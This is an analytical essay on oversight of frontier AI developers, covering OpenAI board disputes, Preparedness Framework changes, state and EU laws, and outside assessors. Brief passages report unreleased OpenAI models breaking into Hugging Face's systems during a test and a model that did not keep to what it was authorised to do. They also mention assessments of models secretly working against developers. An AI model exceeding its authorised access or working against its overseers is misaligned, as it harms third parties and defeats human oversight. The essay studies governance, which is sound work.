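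In 2022 Microsoft tested OpenAI's then-unreleased GPT-4 on Bing users in India. Madhyamam Online's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* summarises an April 2026 New Yorker investigation into the test. According to that investigation, the test bypassed the joint safety board, and OpenAI had reportedly advised Microsoft against it. Microsoft at first denied the test and changed its answer after a former OpenAI employee spoke out, according to a letter to Altman from two members of Congress, Warren and Trahan.

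Rosie Campbell, a former OpenAI employee, described the episode under oath in 2026. *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* reports that she thought the model itself posed no huge risk, but that the company needed to set strong precedents while the stakes were still low. Under cross-examination, she agreed that OpenAI's approach to safety was probably better than that of xAI, Musk's AI company.

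The evidence that Microsoft ran the test without approval is fairly strong, but it is less certain what OpenAI's directors heard about it. Windows Central reported that Altman did not tell the board, and that OpenAI's lead counsel rejected the allegations. If The New Yorker is right, OpenAI's managers did not choose to skip the review. But once the managers knew that Microsoft had skipped it, the directors needed to know too, because a safeguard they relied on had failed to stop a release.

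### GPT-4 Turbo and the sworn accounts

The second episode concerns GPT-4 Turbo, a later version that OpenAI announced in November 2023. Most of the evidence comes from a lawsuit that Musk, an early funder of OpenAI, filed in 2024. According to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026), he accused Altman, OpenAI and others of betraying the organisation's nonprofit mission.

Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, gave the most direct account in a video deposition shown in court in May 2026. According to Peters's *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words*, she testified that Altman had falsely told her the legal department had decided a new model did not need to go through the Deployment Safety Board. Futurism's *Under Oath* describes the statement as incorrect, which leaves open whether he lied or, for instance, misunderstood the legal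 advice.

Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist and one of the directors who dismissed Altman in November 2023, had made the same claim in a 52-page memo to the independent directors that autumn. One section was headed "Lying to Mira About Jason's Opinion About the DSB", referring to Jason Kwon, the executive whose legal opinion was in dispute. Sutskever did not send the memo to Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to make the discussions disappear.

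In the *Videotaped Deposition of Ilya Sutskever*, from October 2025, OpenAI's lawyer asked Sutskever how he knew. He answered that the screenshots in that section came from Murati and that he had never spoken to Kwon about the matter. He did not know whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through the Deployment Safety Board. He had once thought he knew Altman's position on the review, but he now realised that his knowledge was only secondhand. He called such knowledge "an invitation for further investigation".

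Tasha McCauley, another former director, also testified that Altman had wrongly claimed legal clearance for GPT-4 Turbo. She was one of the directors who received Sutskever's memo, so her account may repeat his, which repeats Murati's. Although three people made the allegation under oath, it may rest only on what Murati knew.

According to Murati, Altman made the statement to her, an executive who worked for him. Even if her account is fully accurate, the statement could have misled the board only if he or someone else passed it on to the directors.

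| | India test, 2022 | GPT-4 Turbo, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Best evidence | Testimony, press reports and Microsoft's changed answer | Murati's testimony |
| Who was allegedly misled or not told | The directors | Murati |
| Still unsettled | When OpenAI's managers knew, and what they told the directors | What the lawyers advised, and whether the model had a review |

According to Piedmont Exedra, David Schizer, an expert witness for Musk, testified that a board cannot accept a chief executive releasing a model without a safety review and falsely telling others that none was required. Musk's lawyer had asked him to assume those facts, so his testimony is about a board's duties and does not help establish what Altman did.

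### Toner's account and the replies

Helen Toner, who sat on OpenAI's board until November 2023, made the broadest claim about what the directors heard. In a podcast interview in May 2024, she said that Altman had several times given the board inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes, so the directors could hardly tell how well those processes worked or what needed to change. She said that Altman could always find an innocent explanation, but that the four directors who dismissed him eventually concluded that "we just couldn't believe things that Sam was telling us" (Fortune, 2024).

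Toner later repeated her criticism under oath. In video testimony that the jury saw in 2026, she described a pattern of behaviour that included resisting board oversight (Fortune, 2026). Murati also testified that Altman did not always tell the truth (Bloomberg Government, *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*).

The main evidence on the other side is a review by the law firm WilmerHale, which OpenAI's new board commissioned after Altman returned. OpenAI published a summary in March 2024. The lawyers interviewed dozens of people and examined more than 30,000 documents. They found that the dismissal resulted from a breakdown in the relationship and loss of trust between Altman and the old board, rather than from concerns about the safety or security of products, the pace of development, the company's finances, or its statements to investors, customers or business partners.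 In their view, the old board had acted within its discretion, but Altman's conduct did not require his removal. They also found that the directors had acted quickly, without a full inquiry or giving Altman a chance to answer their concerns.

Bret Taylor, the new chair, responded to Toner's interview by saying he was disappointed that she kept returning to these issues. He cited the review and noted that more than 95% of employees had asked for Altman's reinstatement. In The Economist the same month, Taylor and Larry Summers, another new director, rejected Toner and McCauley's claims. They wrote that they had found Altman highly forthcoming in six months of almost daily contact with the company.

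The replies address only part of Toner's claim. The review's main finding, that the board dismissed Altman because it had lost trust in him, is consistent with her account of directors who had stopped believing him. The finding counts against any suggestion that the old board had found a dangerous product. Because OpenAI published only a summary, outsiders cannot check whether the lawyers looked into particular statements about safety reviews. Taylor and Summers could speak from their own experience, but they joined the board after the disputed events.

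Some evidence also calls for caution about the old board. Sutskever testified that the process before the dismissal was rushed because the board was inexperienced. Toner and Altman had fallen out in October 2023 over a paper she co-wrote that compared OpenAI's approach to safety unfavourably with Anthropic's. Sutskever called publishing it "not far from obviously inappropriate" for a director, and he had at one point supported removing her. This gives readers a reason to want documents as well as recollections, though it doesn't make Toner's statement about safety processes false.

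The trial did not settle whether Altman had misinformed the directors about safety reviews. Musk's claims were about OpenAI's mission and its move towards profit, so the court did not have to decide that question. An advisory jury sided with OpenAI, and the judge adopted its verdict and dismissed the claims, according to KTVU's *Live updates*.

### The Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI's board created a Safety and Security Committee in May 2024 that included Altman. In September the company turned it into an independent oversight committee without him, chaired by Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University. OpenAI announced that executives would brief the committee on safety evaluations of major releases, and that the committee, together with the full board, could delay a release until the company had dealt with safety concerns.

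That power matters only if the committee knows when to use it, and most of what it knows comes from a process that executives run. OpenAI's safety framework, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), sets out this process. Before release, staff put an AI model through automated tests, each with a preset score that would indicate the model may have crossed a capability threshold. They send the results to the Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of OpenAI leaders. If the group decides that the model has crossed a threshold, staff write a report on safeguards, and the group recommends whether to release the model. The chief executive, or someone he designates, then decides.

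The advisory group has expertise but too little independence for its work to count as independent validation. The chief executive or his designate appoints its members for one-year terms, chooses its chair, and can make decisions without the group. The chair has the final say within the group.

Under the framework, the board's committee has "visibility into processes", can review decisions and can demand reports. The full board can reverse a decision. But the test results go to the advisory group, and the framework does not require anyone to send them to the committee before each release. In its 2024 announcement, OpenAI promised briefings on major releases, which partly fills this gap.

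Staff also do not have to tell the committee when they replace a test or change one of the scores fixed in advance. The framework has no procedure for changes to the evaluations comparable to the one in its security rules. For OpenAI's most capable models, those rules require staff to authorise, document, test and approve every change to systems and infrastructure, and to keep records and a way to undo it.

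### What the April 2025 revision changed

OpenAI adopted the first version of the framework in December 2023. According to AGORA's *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, that version created the Safety Advisory Group and limited the release and development of models based on their risk level. The second version, in April 2025, changed what the company measured, how it graded the results and how it judged safeguards.

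| | First version | From April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | Tracked | Outside the framework |
| Nuclear and radiological dangers | Tracked | Under research |
| Autonomy | One tracked category | Self-improvement tracked, the rest under research |
| Levels | Low, medium, high, critical | High, critical |
| Test of safeguards | Repeat the capability tests with safeguards on | Assess each safeguard |

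OpenAI measures tracked categories before every release the framework covers. For categories under research, it promises only to study the danger and develop ways to measure it. To be tracked, a danger must now be plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. "Severe" means that thousands of people would die or be gravely injured, or that economic damage would reach hundreds of billions of dollars.

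The company concluded that persuasion did not meet these criteria. It would deal with political manipulation through its usage rules and misuse investigations. Oren Etzioni, a former head of the Allen Institute for AI, told Fortune (2025) that downgrading deception was a mistake when AI models were becoming more persuasive. An AI safety researcher outside OpenAI found the change reasonable, partly because persuasion is hard to evaluate before release.

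Whichever of them is right, the change affects what directors can learn from a series of reports. In 2024 OpenAI rated its o1 model "medium" for persuasion. Under the new framework, the same model would have no persuasion rating, and the medium level no longer exists. A director comparing summaries from before and after the revision could wrongly conclude from the missing rating that the danger had been resolved. OpenAI said it dropped "low" and "medium" because they played no part in its decisions, but directors can use a move from low to medium as an early warning even if no rule depends on it.

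The new way of judging safeguards is a clearer improvement. Suppose a model answers 60% of a set of dangerous questions correctly without safeguards, and 5% after its developer trains it to refuse. The old approach, which OpenAI itself called flawed, was to repeat the test with safeguards on. The 5% result would make the model look safe, even though a skilled user who got round the refusals could still get correct answers to 60% of the questions. A board used to seeing figures like the 5% would still need someone to explain why the new reports looked so much worse.

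The revision also set its own thresholds for self-improvement. A model reaches the critical level if it can act as a superhuman research scientist, or if it produces a new generation of models in one-fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024 (four weeks instead of 20, for example) and sustains that pace for several months. Anthropic's threshold for automated research requires the rate of progress to double, so the same evidence could meet that threshold but not OpenAI's critical one.

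### Adjusting safeguards to competitors

The most debatable addition lets OpenAI adjust the safeguards it requires of itself if a competitor releases a model with high or critical capabilities and without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened. It must also judge that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the competitor's.

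The argument for this clause is that strict safeguards prevent little harm if dangerous users can turn to a less careful company, but critics could object that it makes OpenAI's standard depend on a competitor's conduct. Suppose OpenAI requires its safeguards to stop 95% of dangerous requests, and a competitor's stop 50%. OpenAI safeguards that stop 70% would fail the original standard but could pass an adjusted one, even though neither the model nor its safeguards had improved.

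The requirement to stay more protective prevents two developers with the same clause from undercutting each other, because each would have to remain more protective than the other. But the least careful developer can still set the minimum for everyone else. The judgement about overall risk is therefore the more important limit, and OpenAI's own staff make that judgement.

Anthropic has a comparable exception for releases it justifies largely by the risk competitors already create, but its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the report supporting such a decision. OpenAI's clause requires a public statement but not directors' approval, so directors could learn of an adjustment at the same time as the public.

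### Who approves a change to the framework

When OpenAI revises its safety framework, the Safety Advisory Group reviews the proposal and makes a recommendation, and the chief executive or someone he designates decides. The board can reverse the decision afterwards, but only if it knows about it. Anthropic's board, by contrast, must approve every revision of that company's framework. OpenAI published its 2025 revision with a list of changes that directors could read. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) presents the revision as a sharper focus on the risks that matter most. It is not publicly known whether the board's Safety and Security Committee discussed the revision before it took effect.

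In May 2026 OpenAI added a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet new laws in California and the European Union. It goes further than the Preparedness Framework in one respect, by requiring staff to present material updates to the Safety and Security Committee "for oversight" and to publish the changes and the reasons for them within 30 days. The committee does not have to approve the updates, and OpenAI does not specify that the committee must see them beforehand. These requirements apply only to the new document, while the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of the company's approach to the most serious risks, according to OpenAI (2026).

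The two documents also define severe risk differently. The newer one counts a risk as severe if a model could materially contribute to more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The older one's financial threshold is more than a hundred times higher. OpenAI had dropped persuasion from the older framework but included it in the newer one as "harmful manipulation", although the company still prefers to monitor for it after release instead of testing for it beforehand. A committee member told that a risk is below the threshold would need to ask which document the staff had used.

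### The rules under pressure in 2026

In July 2026, during a test, unreleased OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The next month, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports that much of the text dated from 2023 and that the company's models were approaching or crossing the framework's thresholds. OpenAI said the rewrite was part of a wider tightening of standards, not only a response to the breach. Its new monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power it needs, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*.

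In its 2025 framework, OpenAI expected to update the rules before any of its models reached a critical level. It was to halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards for such a model. By August 2026 it thought that Astra, a forthcoming model, might already have reached the critical level in cybersecurity, but it had not finished updating the rules. The company had paused some training for two weeks, kept its largest planned run on hold and stopped many Astra-related research projects until they met a stricter security standard. These measures partly fulfilled the promised halt, but executives were setting the new standard when they already had the model it would apply to.

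The people who assess these risks may also have changed. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). A reorganisation would not by itself make the assessments worse, but directors would need to know if different people were now producing them.

In September OpenAI proposed a different kind of evidence in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which argues that a developer should have structured safety documentation before it continues any major run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from trial and error. Ideally this would amount to a safety case, a full argument from evidence that the risk is acceptable, of the kind used in aviation and nuclear power. The company was still working on a framework to make this a rule. Directors could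 learn far more from a safety case than from a score, but they would find it harder to compare with the previous safety case, because staff can change an argument in many places without changing its conclusion.

The same month, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, confirms that the company held the model back. It adds that staff may review safety determinations with the Safety Advisory Group and that the board's committee oversees them.

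An unfavourable test result stopped this release, whereas none of the banks' limits had a similar effect. But the public record does not show when the committee learned of the results, whether it saw them before executives made their decision, or whether it asked for the delay. There is also no publicly known case of the committee stopping a release that OpenAI's executives wanted.

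## AI laws and commitments on changes to safety evaluations

Anthropic and OpenAI wrote their first safety frameworks voluntarily. Three US states and the European Union have since made parts of this practice compulsory. Their laws cover changes to a published framework in much more detail than changes to the tests it relies on.

### California's SB 53

The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025), which took effect in January 2026, covers AI models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Its main duties apply to developers of these models that also had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. These large developers must publish a safety framework and comply with it. The framework must describe how the developer sets capability thresholds for catastrophic risks, assesses whether a model has crossed them, and updates the framework. The developer must review the framework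 at least once a year.

If the developer makes a "material modification" to the framework, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) points out that the law does not define the term. A developer that replaces one test with another therefore decides for itself whether it has modified the framework and whether the modification is material. Because the developer can publish up to 30 days after the change, it could also release a model under the new rules before outsiders have read them.

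When a large developer releases a new model, it must publish a report summarising its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and how far outside evaluators took part. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of the risks from using its models internally, normally every three months. An official comparing several of these summaries might notice a sudden fall in a score, but the developer doesn't have to report that the method changed or what the old method would have shown.

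The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or compliance with the framework, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, which is at most 0.2% of annual revenue for any company subject to the main duties.

Only one provision requires developers to give information to directors. Large developers must let employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents report concerns anonymously. At least once a quarter, developers must share these reports and their responses with officers and directors, except those the employee accuses of wrongdoing. An employee who thought colleagues had weakened a test to get a dangerous model released could use this channel. It is less suited to reporting an honest change that directors ought to know about, because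 the employee must believe there is a specific and substantial danger or a violation of the law.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed an amended version of the state's frontier AI law on 27 March 2026. According to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), it closely follows the Californian law in many respects. It takes effect on 1 January 2027 and sets the same 30-day deadline for publishing a material modification and the reasons for it.

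California requires a framework to describe how the developer "approaches" thresholds and assessments, while the New York Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires it to describe "in detail" how the developer handles them. If that detail includes the evaluation harness, a developer that changes its harness must also revise its framework, and must publish and justify the revision. But the Act doesn't specify how much detail is enough.

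New York also lets a new office in its Department of Financial Services write regulations. The office may consider further reporting requirements that would help safety and transparency, so it could ask for notice of method changes without another law. Developers will send the office their summaries of risks from internal use every three months, or on a different schedule if the office accepts it.

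The maximum penalty under New York's RAISE Act is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The original version allowed $10 million and $30 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The Act has no equivalent of California's quarterly reports to directors.

### Illinois and the annual audit

Illinois became the third state with such a law on 6 July 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) explains that the law goes further than the other two by requiring an independent audit every year. An analysis of SB 53 for the California Assembly describes amendments that would have required annual audits there too, starting in 2030 to give the young AI auditing industry time to grow, but the final law left out this requirement.

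The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires large developers to publish and follow a framework from 1 January 2028. Its rule on material modifications is the same as California's, and its penalties match New York's. Its audits also begin in 2028. The auditor needs experience with specialists in the safety of frontier AI models, and neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other. The developer pays for the audit but cannot make the fee depend on the result.

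The auditor may see everything reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted versions of the documents the developer has published. The developer can restrict copying and note-taking, or require the auditor to read the material on the developer's premises. The auditor reports whether the developer has substantially complied with its duties, explains any material departures and assesses the developer's internal controls in detail. Those controls could include change control for evaluations, though the Act does not mention it.

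Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. The Act does not require anyone to give the report to the board. Directors can read the public version or ask for the full one. As in California, they also receive quarterly reports of employees' concerns.

These state laws may not last in their present form. DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) notes that an executive order by President Trump directs federal agencies to challenge state AI laws they consider too burdensome. The law firm thinks the California and New York laws could be prime targets.

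### The EU AI Act and its code of practice

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose AI models to evaluate those models and to assess and reduce "systemic risks", its term for large-scale harms. A code of practice published in 2025 sets out one way to comply. Signing it is voluntary, but the Act applies to developers whether or not they sign.

A developer that signs the code's safety and security chapter must record how and why its framework changed with each update, then give the European Commission's AI Office the unredacted text within five business days. By the time it releases a new model, it must also give the office a report describing the model's evaluations and their results. If it later has reason to think its case for the model's safety no longer holds, it must update the report and explain the changes. The developer does not have to publish either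 document in full, only summaries where these are needed to assess or reduce the risks.

The AI Office therefore learns of a revised framework sooner than the public does in California, and it sees more. The possible fines are also much larger under the Act. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum would be €600 million.

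The code also gives directors a role that the state laws lack. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) explain in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* that the code's Commitment 8 makes developers assign responsibility for assessing how well they identify, reduce and monitor systemic risks. The results must go to the company's management body or an equivalent such as the board. But directors can receive an assessment of the whole process without learning that staff replaced a particular test.

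### One change of harness under four laws

In a hypothetical case set in 2028, a developer treats an AI model as dangerous if it completes at least 50% of a set of hacking tasks. With the usual harness, a new model completes 56%. Staff switch to a harness that gives the model less time and fewer tools, and its score falls to 44%. The developer's published framework does not change, because in it the developer states the 50% threshold and promises only "a suitable harness". The developer reports that the model is below the threshold and releases it.

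In California, the developer can argue that the 30-day rule does not apply because it has not modified its framework. The public gets a summary of the result from the new harness, but the developer does not have to disclose the result from the old one. If staff chose the weaker harness to get a lower score, the developer's statement that the model is below the threshold could be misleading. But the attorney general would first have to find out about the 56% result, and the developer could reply that the new harness was a more realistic test.

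Using the weaker harness could more clearly break the law if the developer's framework were more specific. If the framework promised to give models at least as much time and as many tools as a skilled attacker would have, using the harness would break that promise. Each of the three states punishes developers for failing to follow their own frameworks, which gives developers a reason to keep them vague. New York's demand for detail partly counteracts that incentive.

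The Illinois audit offers the best chance of discovering the change afterwards, though customers could have been using the model for months by then. An auditor who asked for all the results could find the 56% result. But the audit checks compliance, and the auditor might conclude that the framework allowed any suitable harness. The change is more likely to appear in the assessment of internal controls, perhaps as a criticism that staff replaced a test without recording the reason.

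In the EU, the AI Office would receive the 44% result and a description of the tests by the time the model was released. The code also expects evaluations to be strong enough to draw out what a model can do, so officials could object to a harness that limited the model's performance. They might not notice, though, because the developer does not have to include the old result with the new one in its first report on a model.

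| | Public | Regulator | Board |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | Summary of the new result at release | Same, plus a summary of risks from internal use | Only if an employee reports a concern |
| New York | Same as California | Same as California, plus anything a future regulation requires | No legal route |
| Illinois | Same as California, and perhaps the change itself in the audit report | Same as the public, plus a summary of risks from internal use | Only if an employee reports a concern |
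| EU | Possibly a summary | New result and description of the tests by release | Only if a review of the risk process covers it |

None of the four ensures that a director, an official or a member of the public will see the 56% figure. EU banking law, by contrast, requires a comparison of old and new results when a bank changes a risk model that determines its capital.

### The White House Accord

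Six technology companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, signed a further set of commitments at the White House on 29 September 2026. The Associated Press (2026) reports in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* that the commitments cover internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary, and President Trump said he would name someone to oversee it.

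Listed companies already use the same three safeguards for their accounts. American financial auditors must make sure the audit committee learns of significant changes to critical estimates. An AI auditor with a similar duty could tell directors about the hypothetical developer's new harness, even if the developer's managers preferred not to. Without that duty, a company could have an auditor and an audit committee that never discuss a change of method.

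### OpenAI's embedded assessors

On 12 September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company with access like that of its employees. Anthropic had just made a similar pledge. On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations for a first phase. OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling its commitments under the White House Accord, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, thezvi, which quotes the terms at length.

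| Assessor | Subject | Access |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers' intentions, and whether safeguards would detect it | Selected models, training data, evaluation results, monitoring systems and researchers |
| METR | Unintended behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning | Versions of the model saved during the run, and records of its training, tests and monitoring |
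| Transluce | Quality and coverage of the tests of models' behaviour after training | Selected models, the tests and their results, safety documents and researchers |
| Goodfire | Monitoring and correcting training by studying the inside of models | Researchers working inside OpenAI with Goodfire's own software |

Apollo's terms are the most detailed. It will have six people at OpenAI for four months and will publish two reports covering its methods, conclusions and limitations, including questions it could not assess. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, even when that information is the evidence for a conclusion, but it may not request removals merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions.

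Apollo can publish information from its conversations with OpenAI's employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. For instance, if an engineer told Apollo that staff had switched to a weaker harness, Apollo would need OpenAI's confirmation or its own evidence from the test records before publishing the claim. If OpenAI refused to confirm something, Apollo could report the refusal and explain how it limited Apollo's conclusions.

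Transluce's work comes closest to the problem of changed evaluations. In a six-week assessment, it will examine whether OpenAI's tests of model behaviour are good enough and cover what they should. It cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The two organisations also intend to carry out a second assessment in early 2027, lasting about eight weeks. This would include information on how test results influence release decisions, which could allow an assessor to notice that a new test had determined whether a model was released.

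METR can set its own priorities within its assessment, but OpenAI acknowledges that the scope is narrower than METR proposed. METR wanted a broad survey of cases in which models acted against their developers' intentions. A second assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring systems, depends on further agreement about its scope.

Goodfire will publish some of what it learns, but its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report by The Information, a technology news site, that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had turned it down. Goodfire's work may still be useful, but helping a company improve its models is different from checking the company's claims about them.

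Neither thezvi nor NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes any assessor as having the right to report to OpenAI's directors. The board's Safety and Security Committee could ask to meet the assessors or read unredacted reports. If it doesn't, directors may learn only what the public learns, perhaps months after a release.

### The dispute over employee-level access

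Critics say this falls far short of the access Altman promised. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors have very narrow access and that only two of the organisations seem able to talk to employees. None can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Von Arx argued that interviews matter because employees can tell researchers what they have missed.

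These limits matter particularly for method changes. A test report might describe only the final harness, while messages between engineers or a conversation with the person who ran the tests could reveal that the engineers tried several and kept the one with the lowest score. Mowshowitz adds that none of the four assessments covers whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments.

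Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed also regard the programme as a retreat from Altman's pledge. The three, who had been closely involved in METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, argue that the arrangement makes it easy for OpenAI to hide what it wants. One of them, Mikita Balesni, wrote that outside auditors were still negotiating for small improvements in access the week he left. He had asked colleagues, "Why are we having these conversations at all?", since Altman had already publicly promised the access.

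According to Zvi Mowshowitz, OpenAI said it dismissed the three for sharing information inappropriately during an outside collaboration on safety. The three therefore have their own dispute with the company, but they also know its dealings with assessors first-hand. Mowshowitz thinks the dismissals, justified or not, could make other employees more reluctant to talk to outsiders.

OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list and can seek official statements about what they have learned informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models. The quoted terms support this claim, because Apollo and METR will both see records of training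 that outsiders rarely see.

The lack of a standard is a weaker defence. Altman set one when he promised access like an employee's, and ordinary employees do not need permission to talk to each colleague. OpenAI has good reasons to protect its secrets, but assessors could sign confidentiality agreements, as its staff do. OpenAI calls its existing agreements with assessors a first phase, so they might still develop into something closer to the pledge.

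Outside evaluators have also worked with Anthropic since its pledge. NPR reports that METR's November assessment of the company's research raised concerns about how close leading developers are to having AI build more powerful AI by itself. Though heavily redacted, the assessment shows that Anthropic let outsiders examine a sensitive question, but not that they have the continuing, employee-level access the company pledged.

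### Internal audit at AI developers

An internal audit department could have permanent access to a developer's records and report directly to its board. Internal auditors check whether their own organisation's controls work, and they are standard at banks and listed companies. Gomez and colleagues found little evidence that AI developers had anyone checking their governance as a whole or their compliance with their own safety frameworks. Most outside checks covered particular AI models or computer security.

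They propose three levels of audit. Model-level audits would check whether evaluations and safeguards are valid, including whether tests of dangerous abilities reflect how the AI model really behaves. System-level audits would examine matters such as access controls, monitoring and incident response. Governance-level audits would cover release decisions, safety committees, board oversight and how staff pass warnings upwards.

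Reviewing the hypothetical harness change would take at least two of these. Someone checking the tests could discover that the new harness gave the model too little time, and a governance auditor could find that nobody had told the directors about the 56%. Either alone might miss the problem, because the auditor could accept a sound-looking approval that rests on a poor test, and the test reviewer could accept a well-designed test whose results can't be compared with earlier ones.

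The head of internal audit would propose a work plan, and the board would approve it. Directors could therefore ask for an audit of every evaluation that staff had changed in the past year. They would not need to know about a particular change beforehand, which is useful when managers decide what appears in board papers.

The most obvious objection to auditing AI models is cost. Audits need scarce specialists, secure access to the models and repeated testing, and they can delay a release. Their results also go out of date quickly, as developers change their models and users find new ways round safeguards. Gomez and colleagues reply that many developers already use outside evaluators before release, which means much of what audits need is already in place. Governance audits are cheaper and their results stay current for longer, but they provide less direct evidence about what a model can do.

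The paper cites an estimate that developers release a major model about every 110 days. At that rate, a developer with one audit a year would release about three models between audits, and its directors might rely on a faulty test three times before learning of the fault. Continuous checks could catch it sooner but would interrupt safety staff more often. As a compromise, a company could audit its governance annually and check its evaluations before each major release.

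An auditor who understands financial controls may also lack the skill to recognise a weak evaluation harness. The paper suggests a small permanent team that hires outside specialists for technical work. This would keep most sensitive information inside the company, although the specialists would still need to see some of it. The company could give people different levels of access, or have them work in a secure room from which they cannot take data.

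The hardest objection to answer is that internal auditors may lack independence. The company pays their salaries and often gives them shares that rise in value when a product succeeds. The paper cites an earlier warning by Jonas Schuett that real independence would be difficult to preserve in fast-moving, founder-led companies. Outsourcing the whole department could reduce this pressure, but it would expose more secrets, and an outside firm might still want its contract renewed. Reporting to the board helps only if the directors are willing to act against the chief executive.

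Banks' experience gives some reason for caution. An internal audit at Credit Suisse found widespread limit breaches five months before Archegos defaulted, but the bank failed to deal with Archegos, its most dangerous client, in time.

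## What the cases share, where they differ, and which safeguards would have helped

The five companies changed very different things, and outsiders know the size of the effect in only two cases.

| | What changed | Size of the effect | Who wanted it | Who was told | What the oversight body did |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JPMorgan, 2012 | Risk model for value-at-risk (VaR) | $132 million to $66 million | The office over its limit | Senior managers, including the chief executive; outside directors probably not | Nothing known until after the losses |
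| Silicon Valley Bank, 2022 | Assumed duration of deposits | Not published, but enough to end a breach for a time | Bank officers | Supervisors; the board's Risk Committee, the FDIC alleges | Supervisors recorded no concern; no known objection from directors |
| Credit Suisse, 2020 | Market fall assumed for one client | $921 million to just under $500 million | The business that earned revenue from the client | Credit risk managers, who agreed; directors probably not | Nothing, probably because the board had not heard of the client |
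| Anthropic, reported in 2024 | Tests of autonomous ability | Not published | Staff, who thought the new tests more accurate | The public, in October 2024; earlier reports to the board are private | Approved a policy that lets staff change tests without it |
| OpenAI, 2022 and 2023 | Whether a release needed a safety review | No figure involved | Microsoft in 2022; disputed for 2023 | Directors not told in 2022, according to press reports | Dismissed Altman after losing trust in him; the role of safety reviews is disputed |

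### How the cases differ

At each bank, a risk figure was over its limit, and the people who wanted the new method stood to gain from a lower figure. Nothing public suggests that Anthropic's staff were trying to avoid an unwelcome result, and the company reported the change without being forced to by a loss or an investigation.

OpenAI's case needs different remedies because no score changed. A skipped review leaves nothing to recalculate, so for each release directors would need a record of whether the review took place and, if it didn't, who decided to skip it.

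Nobody has proved that anyone at these companies deliberately hid a method change from the directors. At JPMorgan, a written plan shows the motive for the change, but not an intention to conceal it. The law firm that investigated Credit Suisse found no fraud. The allegation against Altman is more serious because it concerns a false statement, but he allegedly misled an executive rather than a director. A safeguard that required proof of bad intent would therefore have helped little. Staff can follow a rule to report every large change without first deciding whether a colleague is honest.

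In all three cases, someone with the authority to object knew of the change and allowed it. JPMorgan's chief executive had read the forecast, Credit Suisse's credit risk managers agreed to the milder scenario, and Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors heard the proposal three months in advance. Notifying the same people again would have added little. Directors were further from the business and might have asked harder questions, but the cases offer no direct evidence that they would have.

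### Were the banks exceptions?

These bank cases are well documented because each ended in a collapse or a loss of billions of dollars. For its JPMorgan report, the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations collected nearly 90,000 documents and reviewed more than 200 recorded calls and message exchanges. Nobody collects such evidence about a bank whose method understated risk but never led to a loss, so the cases can't show how common the problem is. Studies of many banks can at least show whether reported risk tends to be too low when a low figure benefits the bank most.

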